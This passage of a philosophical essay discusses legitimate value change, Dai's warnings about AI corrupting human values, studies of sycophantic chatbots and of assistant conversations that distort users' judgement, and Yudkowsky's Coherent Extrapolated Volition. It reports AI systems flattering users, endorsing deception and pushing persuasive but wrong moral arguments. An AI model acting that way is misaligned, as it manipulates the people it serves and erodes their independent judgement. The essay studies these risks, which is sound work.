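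Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel chose to explore the music and could have slowed down, stopped or tried something else at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first few meetings, but the cult then worked to take away her control over what was happening to her. Ammann treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a video site keeps recommending clips about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for a new interest either, and the site's owners chose the algorithm largely to make money. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

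On this account, AI systems could cause illegitimate changes in people's values, for instance if a system that predicts what people want also makes them more like its predictions. They could also prevent legitimate changes. A music service that had recorded Daniel's boredom at that first concert might never have played him jazz again. Ammann also worries that once people's values are turned into explicit measures, people may stop exploring what else might be worth caring about. Designers who wanted only to avoid manipulation could freeze everyone's tastes, but she thinks this would also wrong people.

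### Hard cases for self-determination

An antidepressant can change what a person wants without giving her any reason to want it. A patient who had stopped caring about her friends may care about them again after six weeks, though she has learned nothing new about them. If legitimate change had to come from reasons, her recovery would be suspect. Under Ammann's criterion it is legitimate, which is more sensible, because she chose the drug, knew what it was for, and can stop taking it. Depression had probably also weakened her ability to run her own life, so the treatment may leave her with more self-determination than before.

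The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who became confident and sociable on Prozac. After she came off it, she told him she was no longer herself. This is hard to weigh, since the months on Prozac may have changed her idea of who she was. But she was off the drug when she said it, so it is better evidence than praise from someone still taking it.

Upbringing is a harder case because a small child has too few settled values to direct the formation of her own character. Parents who refused to influence her would leave the job to other children and advertisers. Ammann says that her account still has to face cases from parenting and education. The most natural extension is to ask whether an upbringing leaves the child able to revise her values later. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", which parents can violate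 by closing off choices before their children are old enough to make them. On this view, parents may teach their daughter a religion, but they should also let her learn to read widely and meet people who live differently. Genetic editing that made her incapable of wanting anything but drudgery would badly violate this right. Reasonable people disagree about where many traditional upbringings fall between these two cases.

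L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for choices that adults make freely. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent can do both. Paul imagines people who have the chance to become vampires. All their friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that no human could understand. They can't work out the expected utility because they don't know what a vampire's life is like or whether to use their human values or the vampire's. Paul suggests that in such cases people should ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

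A woman who decides to have a child meets one half of Ammann's criterion, because she has determined her own course, but fails the other, because she can't reverse the change if she dislikes the person she becomes. Calling parenthood illegitimate for that reason would be absurd. One of Ammann's readers compared such changes to a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The philosopher Agnes Callard helps somewhat with cases like Daniel's. She argues that people can act rationally on a partial sense of a value that they hope to grasp more fully later. This fits a woman who has spent time with her nieces and suspects that she would love being a mother, but it fits the vampire case less well, because nobody can experience part of being a vampire before becoming one.

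People sometimes endorse a change that others forced on them, so a bad origin is a reason to re-examine a value but not proof that the value is bad. Suppose a girl's parents make her practise the piano for years while she protests, and at thirty she plays every day for pleasure and is grateful to them. It would be odd to tell her that her love of music is not really hers. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who notes that people may recognize that they acquired a belief under coercion and still maintain that they would have come to it in complete freedom.

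Elsa is grateful to the cult too, but her gratitude counts for less because the cult's methods would have made her grateful for anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that those methods produce devotion in 95 per cent of members whether or not the object is worth loving. Her devotion is then no evidence about whether jazz is worth loving. Suppose also that careful listening like Daniel's leads to love in 60 per cent of cases when the music is worth it and in 20 per cent when it is not. Someone who began by thinking it even odds that jazz was worth loving should, after hearing about Daniel, put the chance at 75 per cent, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. How far to trust a person's approval of a change therefore depends on how the change came about. The pianist's approval is better evidence than Elsa's, since plenty of children whose parents make them practise grow up to hate the piano.

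### When the process and the result disagree

A fair process can end badly. Armstrong's seven selves each chose their successor freely, and the last wanted to destroy all life to protect some rocks. In a more ordinary case, friends who mildly dislike foreigners might talk about it every week, each free to leave at any time, and end up hating foreigners. They would meet Ammann's criterion at least as well as Finley does. An unfair process can also end well. A government might end foot-binding through heavy fines and one-sided propaganda, and the girls who grew up able to walk would have no reason to regret it. Ammann accepts that her criterion would usually forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she thinks that people who gave up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

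It therefore makes sense to use both tests, for different purposes. People can examine the process while a change is under way and before they agree about the right answer. They can ask whether those affected know who is influencing them and why, whether they can hear the other side, and whether they can stop. A manipulator cannot meet these conditions just by leaving people satisfied with the result. But someone also has to look at where the change is heading, because a long series of free choices can lead to an outcome that nobody would have accepted at the start.

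If a change ends well but came about unfairly, people can keep the new value and still refuse to allow the method again. The daughters' freedom from foot-binding is no reason to trust the government's next campaign. If a change seems to be heading for disaster, the sensible response is to pause while people still want to be able to turn back, even if each step was fair. Requiring every change to pass both tests would also block some good ones, including the peace button and perhaps the end of foot-binding. How many good changes a society should give up to avoid the bad ones depends on how bad the worst of them are.

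One of Ammann's readers pointed out that rulers and employers have long shaped people's values for their own benefit, for example by encouraging jingoism or devotion to a career. Ammann agreed, and added that nobody can judge legitimacy from outside history. The values of people who apply either test today came partly from processes that would fail it.

### How well-meaning AI could corrupt values

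Manipulators like Elsa's cult intend to change people, but in 2018 Wei Dai argued that AI systems could corrupt human values even while trying to help. Image-recognition networks fail on unfamiliar images, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations. They developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range people's judgements may be close to random.

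Without disobeying anyone, a helpful AI could take people outside the conditions in which their moral judgment is reliable. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up. It might offer pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist, as some video games already do. If they asked for help with a moral question, it might search for the argument they would find most convincing and come up with one that was extremely persuasive but wrong.

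Dai illustrates the problem with a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether he may shut the game down, whether saving it first makes a difference if he never intends to resume it, and whether he may delete one of two identical copies. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe choice, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Few people have intuitions about these questions that they would want to rely on.

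Dai was also concerned about AI systems that deliberately corrupt people's values on behalf of their owners. He thought attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired view, and so can train a system to bring that about. A defender needs a system that can tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Someone could refuse all outside contact, but then she would stop learning from other people. That is a serious loss for people who think their values might be wrong, though isolation suits those who are already certain.

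A reader questioned whether values can be corrupt at all. An image-recognition network is wrong when it labels a cat as a dog, because there is a fact about which animal it is. But the standard for judging a person's values is those values themselves, so it seems they can't be wrong. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but replied that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A value with a deep philosophical justification has a better claim to be someone's own than one she acquired when a cosmic ray hit her brain, and he thought reactions to utterly strange situations were more like the cosmic-ray value. This is persuasive, but it gives no way to tell a person's real values from her random reactions.

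The blogger cousin_it thought moral reflection was the danger and gut feelings were the safeguard. A grand theory of society may imply that a whole class of people has to die, and an ordinary person's horror at killing may stop him from acting on it. Dai answered that gut feelings come from the same narrow range of experience and are no help with the creatures in the game. He later suggested using reasoning and gut feelings to check each other. When the two conflict, a person feels confused, and that is often a good time to stop. The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, or when the person trusts one so strongly that it overrides the other.

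Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the problem was real but thought that work on it would do roughly a tenth as much good as work on making AI try to do what people want. He argued that people who care about drift already have a reasonable idea of how to avoid it. A person could think in a protected setting, at her own pace, while AI systems looked after her interests outside, and take control of her resources when she was ready. He thought the larger obstacle was that most people do not care how their values change. Dai put the risk from well-meaning AI at more than 20 per cent if superhuman AI came fairly soon. The two disagree partly about whether indifference is a reason for less concern. If most people would not bother to use the protection, they would remain exposed even if it worked for those who did.

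### What AI use does to people's own judgement

Since 2025 researchers have begun to measure some milder forms of what Dai described. The persuasion experiments with chatbots tested deliberate attempts to change opinions, but in ordinary use the danger is that an assistant may agree with people too much. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Those who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

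By Ammann's criterion, these people are in much the same position as Finley, because they chose to ask and could have stopped. But the flattery made them less likely to see a reason to stop, and a company that trains its models on users' ratings will tend to produce more flattery. The experiments measured what people intended to do about a single conflict, so they do not show that anyone came to value friendship less. That might happen to someone who took every quarrel to such an adviser for ten years, but no study has lasted that long.

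Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether confidence affected critical thinking or the reverse. Still, if people who trust AI also think less critically about its answers to moral questions, they will make less use of the powers that Buchanan and Powell regard as essential to moral progress.

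In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They searched for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to make value judgements that were not her own or act against her values. In some, the assistant declared a partner or relative to be in the wrong. In others, it wrote complete messages about personal matters, which users appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Because hundreds of millions of people use such assistants, even that low rate means a great many conversations. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they usually could not tell what users did afterwards or whether users would have decided differently alone. Users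 rated the riskier conversations higher than the others, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have concluded that the riskier conversations went better.

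## Which changes in values would be morally indefensible

Nobody can tell whether a change in values is heading for disaster without some idea of what would count as one. There are at least four plausible tests. A change might be indefensible if it destroys a moral core that all human societies share, if it leaves nobody with a life worth living, if people bring it about by violence against others who already exist, or if earlier people would reject it after full reflection. In the usual version of the story, a universe of paperclips is indefensible by all four tests, so their supporters can seem to agree. But the tests differ on slavery, artificial happiness and many other things.

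### The core that all societies share

The commenter on "Value Deathism" who separated modern Western values from a core common to all civilizations thought that Nesov's opponents didn't mind losing the Western values and had not considered losing the core. Another reader suspected that people who accept value change picture descendants who share their deepest values and understand those values better. He thought they find it hard to imagine a mind with really different values, and tend to think of a paperclip maximizer as a clever eccentric who loves paperclips. On the *shared-core test*, a change is indefensible only if people lose something that every human society so far has valued.

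Yudkowsky expects such a core for a biological reason. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he argues that complex biological machinery must be nearly the same in every member of a sexually reproducing species. If an adaptation needs six genes, each carried independently by a tenth of the population, only one person in a million has all six (0.1⁶), so natural selection can barely favour the adaptation. Such machinery therefore evolves gene by gene, and a new gene spreads only once the genes it depends on are nearly universal. Emotions need complex machinery, so all peoples should have them. Yudkowsky also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits so common that fieldworkers hardly bother to report them, such as joking, telling stories, marrying and making promises.

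This is better evidence that people share emotions than that they share values. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but some people feel much more of it than others, and psychopaths may feel none. The biology is also open to dispute. One reader pointed out that a gene that depends on another gene can spread even if only a fifth of the population has that other gene, as long as it does no harm to everyone else. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a reply to the idea of psychological unity, cites Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly through a population and have powerful effects.

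In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, the anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for shared values more directly by testing whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property. They searched 3,460 paragraphs from ethnographies of 60 societies for signs that people considered any of these good or bad. In 961 of 962 instances, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

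The figure of 961 out of 962 makes the core look more solid than it is. On average, the ethnographies contained evidence of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, and only nine of the 60 societies had evidence of fairness. Curry and colleagues reasonably attribute this in part to patchy records and their narrow definition of fairness, but missing evidence doesn't show that a value was present. They also counted the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. Researchers who later analyzed the same archive by computer found most of the seven values in most societies. However, *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the underlying theory neglects disgust, which underlies many ideas of purity, so the contents of the core depend partly on the theory a researcher starts with.

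The shared-core test is attractive because it doesn't favour the opinions of any one century. *Basic Moral Values* (1995) argues that agreement across cultures separates core values from secondary ones and lets people check whether their whole culture has gone wrong because of local circumstances. C. S. Lewis had appealed to a similar core in the 1940s.

But such a general core permits a great deal. Curry and colleagues noted that societies differed over who could own what, and that some allowed people to own each other. A society could therefore abolish slavery, or bring it back, and still respect property, because only its rules about what people can own would have changed. The core also includes revenge, deference to superiors and favouritism towards one's own group. Many reformers would be glad to see a society give these up, but the shared-core test would count all three as losses.

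A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that what all humans have in common can't settle a moral dispute between two of them, because no human could hold a view that was really contrary to human nature. This is a good point about disputes among people alive now, but it no longer applies once parents can edit their children's motives or machines make the decisions, because these successors might lack that shared nature altogether.

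Even then, the test could miss the worst case, because ethnographers have never needed to record whether the members of a society were conscious. The modules in Bostrom's uninhabited society trade with one another. They might keep their contracts, respect property and divide disputed resources without feeling anything, and so do much of what Curry and colleagues were looking for.

### What makes any life worth living

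On the *worthwhile-life test*, a change is indefensible if it leads to a future in which nobody has a life worth living, whatever customs they follow. Near the end of "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky lists what a worthwhile life might need: consciousness, enjoyment, experiences that don't keep repeating, concern for something beyond one's own pleasant feelings, learning, discovery and free choice. The uninhabited society fails this test for the same reason that most people recoil from it, but a future of beings with no human features or customs could pass.

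People disagree about which changes in values would be indefensible. Some of Yudkowsky's readers did not share his view that endless repetition would make a universe worthless. One found an eerie beauty in the thought of a silent Earth with ruins among the trees and nobody left to see them, although he was himself a living observer imagining it. Others argued about a future in which intelligent octopuses build a civilization with art, music and science after humans die out. One reader held that it would contain nothing of value, because no humans would be there to value it. Another said that if humans were going to die out anyway, he would pay something to make sure the octopuses came into existence.

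More people would agree on a shorter list, but it would rule out less. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine*, which could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. But the people in the tank could be conscious, delighted and never bored, so the list would rule out their lives only if it required their experiences to connect them to something real. Milder versions may be easier to build. According to The Independent, Bostrom now discusses a distant future in which brain implants could provide pleasure or satisfaction to people who never had to move.

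Bostrom's world of joyless labour, where people might work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure, is a clearer failure if it really is joyless. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later warned against judging such a life by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. He asks instead whether a typical uploaded worker would suffer or enjoy the task. If the workers feel no enjoyment, their world fails even a short list of values. If they love their work, a critic has to object that they lack variety, friendship or freedom, and a worker could reply that she misses none of them.

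### Violence against people who exist

Goertzel's objection to killing people or changing them by force suggests a test that doesn't depend on what future people value. Under this *violence test*, a change in values is indefensible if somebody kills, injures or forcibly alters existing people to bring it about. People who disagree about pleasure, religion and art mostly agree that they don't want to be killed, so they can support this test without settling their other disputes. They can also apply it early, because witnesses can report an attack now, while nobody can yet observe whether life in 2500 will be worth living.

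However, a society can lose everything of value without anyone being attacked. Its members could enter experience machines one household at a time, or stop having children and leave the world to machines that feel nothing. Parents could design embryos to grow up loving drudgery, which on many views would not injure any existing person.

Some good changes have also come about violently. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by fighting for it, and emancipation in the United States followed a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Britain made much the same moral change by legislation when Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire and paid the slaveholders £20 million. A defender of the violence test can answer that slavery was constant violence, so the people who fought it were protecting its victims. I have no moral objection to that answer, but it requires a judgement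 about whose violence is justified, and slaveholders judged that differently.

 The violence test therefore works better as a limit on methods than as a description of bad outcomes.

### What earlier people would reject on reflection

The idea of an indefensible departure rests on the *reflection test*, under which a change in values is indefensible if earlier people would still reject it once they fully understood it. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on a similar kind of idealized reflection. The test's main advantage is that it leaves room for people to learn, as they did about interest on loans, without anyone having to draw up a list of values in advance.

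Its main weakness is that earlier people can disagree even after reflection, as a slaveholder and the people he has enslaved might. If he still wants to keep them enslaved, abolition is indefensible by his verdict but not by theirs, and somebody has to decide how to combine the two verdicts.

If one informed person's objection is enough to condemn a change, a slaveholder can block abolition. If everyone must object, one supporter can excuse almost any change. Under a majority rule, the result depends on which population is counted. In the late eighteenth century, roughly nine in ten people in Jamaica were enslaved, so their votes alone would have carried abolition there. In the slave states of the United States in 1860, about one in three people were enslaved, so if every free person there had defended slavery on reflection, which is doubtful, a majority would have condemned abolition. Nobody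 thinks slavery was worse in Jamaica because enslaved people made up a larger share of the population.

### The bargain in *Three Worlds Collide*

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate his views on the nature of morality, and several of these tests conflict in it. A human starship meets two alien species near an exploding star. The Babyeaters eat most of their children and believe this is right, though the children are conscious and take days to die in their parents' stomachs. The Superhappies feel no pain, communicate through sex and want everybody else to be happy. They are horrified by the Babyeaters and, according to Tropedia's *Three Worlds Collide*, equally revolted by the way humans treat their own children.

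In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies, by far the most powerful of the three species, propose that all three change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would produce extra infants and eat most of them shortly before consciousness began. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse, and intend to change them by force.

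Akon, who commands the human ship, thinks people would become less than human, but not much less, since they would still have art, stories and love. He also notices that the Superhappies have offered humans compensation, which the humans had not thought of offering the Babyeaters.

In one of the story's two endings, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, which Yudkowsky labelled the true ending, a crew member drugs Akon, and the others blow up a human colony's star to cut off the route to Earth. The crew gives the colony's fifteen billion people less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. Under the violence test, the Superhappies are wrong to attack the Babyeaters, but the crew is also wrong, even though it acted to preserve human values. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters, so the humans also leave the Babyeaters to be forced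 to undergo what humans would not accept for themselves.

All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* reports that many readers preferred the ending in which humanity accepts the Superhappies' bargain. It suggests that the story fails as a warning against a life of mere pleasure because the Superhappies have friends, create things and make discoveries. Other readers called the bargain absurdly one-sided, arguing that people care more about remaining themselves than about another species' jokes. One reader proposed that people should feel no pain by default but be able to switch it on.

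Another reader asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting new species and changing a little for each. The same question applies to humans. If every bargain gave equal weight to the values of three parties, original human values would count for a third after one bargain, a ninth after two, and a twenty-seventh (about 4 per cent) after three. A person might reasonably accept the first bargain but reject the third.

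### Five cases

The table applies all four tests to the same cases. It assumes that everyone enters the experience machines freely, that Bostrom's workers are conscious but get no enjoyment, and that these workers displaced their rivals by peaceful competition. For the novella, the case is what the Superhappies propose to do to humans.

| Change | Shared core | Worthwhile life | Violence | Reflection |
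|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end of slavery, as a slaveholder sees it | Tolerable | Tolerable | Depends on the method | Indefensible, if he would still object when fully informed |
| Acceptance of experience machines | Probably indefensible | Tolerable, unless the list requires contact with reality | Tolerable | Disputed |
| Endless work without enjoyment | Depends on the list | Indefensible | Tolerable | Indefensible to nearly everyone |
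| The Superhappies' bargain | Disputed | Tolerable | Indefensible, because force stands behind it | Disputed |
| A universe of paperclips | Indefensible | Indefensible | Indefensible, if the machine kills people to make it | Indefensible to nearly everyone |

Some of the verdicts on the shared core need explaining. A man in an experience machine may feel that he is helping his brother, but Curry and colleagues studied what people actually do for one another, and if everyone lived in such a machine, nobody would do anything for anyone else. Bostrom's workers might do fairly well on Curry and colleagues' list, since they could keep agreements and obey their superiors, but they would do badly on Brown's because they no longer joke or tell stories. The Superhappies' bargain leaves reciprocity and loyalty intact, but it would remove the ability to withstand pain, which Curry and colleagues counted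 as a form of bravery. Eating infants also fits poorly with a duty to care for one's offspring, even if the infants are not yet conscious.

The violence test is the only one that allows the case of the joyless workers, because it doesn't depend on what their lives are like. The reflection test is the only one that could make the end of slavery itself indefensible, and only if the slaveholder's verdict is decisive. The worthwhile-life test handles both cases well but is weak on the experience machine, where adding a single item to the list changes the verdict.

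Not everyone agrees that even filling the universe with paperclips would be morally indefensible. If humanity had already died out peacefully, a machine could do it without violence to anyone. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that several paperclip maximizers, from different galaxies and with slightly different ideas of a paperclip, might make an interesting universe, though he would still have fought them. Another argued that a machine that could master fusion and take stars apart could hardly be dull. Both were imagining how such a universe would look to an observer, but it would have no observers, except perhaps the machines themselves.

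### Whether "indefensible" marks a sharp class

Thoughtful people agree about which extreme futures would be indefensible but not about much else, which suggests that indefensible changes don't form a sharp class. Carlsmith's friends would be content with perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky regards as a ruined future. The philosopher David Pearce argues on his website, HedWeb, for using biotechnology to secure the well-being of all sentient creatures. He expects parents who choose their children's genes to select against some of the nastier ones, and hopes that people will become happier and perhaps kinder as a result. Many people would welcome a good part of this, but others would see it as the first step in the Superhappies' bargain.

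There is a good case for treating this question as one of degree. One reader of "Value is Fragile" thought that any animal that evolved to feel pleasure and pain matters less than a human and more than a paperclip. He asked anyone who disagreed to say whether chimpanzees matter and, if they don't, whether *Homo erectus* did. He also noticed that the essay's claim about futures that don't inherit human morals seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's own novella, in which the humans care desperately about the Babyeaters' children, who inherited nothing from humans. Someone replied that stories are not evidence, which is true, but the reader's view about animals didn't depend on the story.

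His main opponent thought that octopuses in themselves were worth little more than paperclips. But he also graded futures by how closely they resembled what he currently valued, and asked whether he would enjoy living in them. On either view, one future can be better than another without a precise point at which a future becomes indefensible, though the two men would score the octopus civilization very differently.

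Their disagreement suggests that whether a change is indefensible also depends on who is judging. If the Babyeaters ran the shared-core test on their own species, they would find that every Babyeater society eats its children, and conclude that nobody could defend ending the practice. A human who says they are wrong is applying human standards. One of Yudkowsky's readers accepted this, saying that human morality is better "in the sense that it is ours" and that anyone who has values must at some point put them ahead of conflicting ones.

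Like the relativist who opposes slavery, a person who thinks her moral verdict depends on her values can still argue for it and act on it. *Basic Moral Values* therefore overstates the danger when it warns that, without some objective standard, people have only taste as a basis for objecting to a Hitler or an Idi Amin. Such a person can't, however, say that a fully informed and consistent Babyeater has made a mistake. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can say so, but he has no agreed method for finding those truths, and he may be mistaken himself.

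Judges who differ in this way can still agree about particular futures, and they agree most about those with no conscious beings or no enjoyment. Those futures fail even the shortest list of what makes life worth living, and nearly everyone alive today would probably reject them on reflection. It therefore seems best to call a change "indefensible" only if it fails both of these tests by a wide margin, and to treat violence as a separate objection to how people bring a change about. This definition covers Bostrom's two worlds and the paperclips, but not the end of slavery or a voluntary move into experience machines. Anyone who thinks such a move would be a catastrophe will find the definition too narrow.

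## What the Friendly AI project set out to prevent

A narrow definition of "indefensible" leaves out many changes that people might bitterly regret, and anyone who builds a very powerful AI must also decide what it should do about those. In his writings on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky expected people's values to change a great deal, and he wanted the AI to leave room for this even though he thought some of the results would horrify anyone alive today. He wanted to prevent changes not guided by any human standard, and above all the loss of the standards people use to revise their values. This covers more than the empty and joyless futures, but far less than every departure from present opinion.

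He stated this aim most fully in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He thought choosing the AI's goal was easier than designing a framework for its goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity, and he warned that the choice of goal was too much fun to argue about. Anyone who wanted to speculate on the SL4 mailing list about what such an AI would do first had to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for every 48 hours of discussion.

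### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this could tell him, open both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond. Just giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision. His *volition* is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out, from what a person is like now, what he would want under better conditions.

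In the box example, Fred's decision differs from his volition because he lacks a single fact. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks him how to program a powerful AI. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. By the time he wrote the program, he might have become someone today's Fred wouldn't recognize. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what either of those things is.

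Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, and it has three grades.

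| Distance | How the present person would respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | He would readily agree once someone explained | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B |
| Medium | He would need long education and argument, and then find it obvious | Fred comes to see that he wants to kill a man out of hatred, and is horrified |
| Long | He would find it incomprehensible, and not merely annoying | Fred's remote future self prizes something for reasons he can't follow |

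Between friends, Yudkowsky would permit only the short distance. People are bad at predicting each other and too ready to run other people's lives for their own good, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should drop the matter. Yudkowsky sets a different rule for very powerful machines, because a genie that warned Fred and then granted him a fatal wish when he insisted would not have helped him. The point about genies is fair, but the people who program the AI have the same tendency to interfere as Fred's friends.

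### The clauses of the definition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to all of humanity. Its definition begins with four changes that the AI imagines making to people. First, they know more, as Fred does when he learns about box B. Second, they think faster. Fred has planned an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, but with another week's thought he would find a way to reach it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Third, they are more the people they wished they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but he really hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred hated less, he would reject the plan, so the AI does not count killing Steve as part of his volition. Fourth, they have grown up farther together. This change is included because people change one another's minds, and a person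 who did all his thinking in a padded cell would turn out differently.

The remaining clauses limit what the AI may do with the results. It acts only where the extrapolation converges. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it leaves their options open. It also acts only where people's wishes cohere, which depends on the strength and clarity of the wishes as well as the number of people who hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. The AI considers only the desires that a person would want it to consider, and it may rewrite or replace the procedure if that is what people would want.

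These clauses separate guided from unguided change. The AI should count a change in Fred's values as his own if he would make it after learning a fact or hearing an argument, but not if it would happen only because a drug or a clever advertiser altered him. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky rejects the simpler instruction to predict what civilization will believe in a thousand years and act on it, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer. Even if the AI did nothing, everyone might by then have accidentally reduced themselves to mindless bliss while trying to modify their own brains.

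The clause about the people we wished we were is the riskiest, because people can have bad wishes about themselves. A man brought up to despise weakness might wish he were more ruthless. Yudkowsky thinks most people want to be better in a sense he would recognize, but he calls his evidence for this "worthless reasoning".

### Why a warning counts for more than a demand

Suppose the AI extrapolates people so far that nobody today could understand the result, and finds an 80 per cent chance that these remote selves attach huge value to cheesecake. A machine that simply maximized expected value would multiply 0.8 by a huge number and start filling people's lives with cheesecake. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not do this, but that the prediction is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

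A demand for one of a thousand possible futures rules out the other 999, while a warning against one rules out only that one. A warning therefore needs less agreement and may come from more distant selves, whereas distance, spread and muddle quickly weaken a demand. If too much of the extrapolation is chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

This asymmetry suits anyone who fears ruinous drift but has no picture of an ideal society. People could stop a slide into Bostrom's uninhabited society without agreeing on what to have instead. However, a demand can be disguised as a warning. "Let nobody live without cheesecake" is worded as a prohibition but rules out nearly every future. Yudkowsky can answer that the AI should judge an instruction by how many futures it rules out rather than by its wording. But that count depends on how the possible futures are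 divided up, and he gives no method for dividing them.

### What Yudkowsky withdrew within two days

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this scheme two days after writing it, and left both versions in the essay. He had been confusing the *initial dynamic* with a pleasant world that an AI might maintain, one with a few simple background rules that everyone could learn. The initial dynamic is the procedure that the programmers start with, and it is meant to find out what people would want in its place. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence, including the greater weight given to warnings, belonged mainly to the pleasant world. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not make it too hard to replace.

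His reason was that a rule requiring broad agreement is very hard to remove. If people need a compromise to change anything, they also need one to drop that requirement, and the programmers' first attempt might last for ever. He therefore thought a sufficiently strong result should be able to rewrite the whole procedure at once. He kept the extrapolation, the AI's freedom to replace itself, and the provision that it should shut down if people would not want their volitions extrapolated. He also kept some of the special weight given to warnings, since a set of questions and answers at the end of the essay still protects "long-distance vetoes".

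The revision makes the first version easier to correct, but it no longer guarantees warnings. An extrapolated humanity that cared little for them could abolish them, and it could also choose value lock-in. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor to his procedure would contain a bill of rights, and that people might make it binding on every later system, even if they later changed their minds. He refused to write such a bill himself because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He therefore objected to programmers making permanent rules, but not to permanent rules as such.

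### Room for moral growth

Two of Yudkowsky's aims for the project are to "encapsulate moral growth" and to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind". He thought that people had improved morally over the last few thousand years and probably had a long way to go. Slavery once seemed normal to most people, and some ordinary practice today may look just as bad to people who have thought further. His candidates, not all of them serious, include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-produced tools. An extrapolation should reach far enough to show that such a practice is wrong before people continue it for centuries.

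This is why he would not give the AI a list of moral principles. If human beings had 245 basic drives and the programmers copied ten of them, the AI would disregard the other 235. Even a complete list of present values would leave out whatever people had yet to learn.

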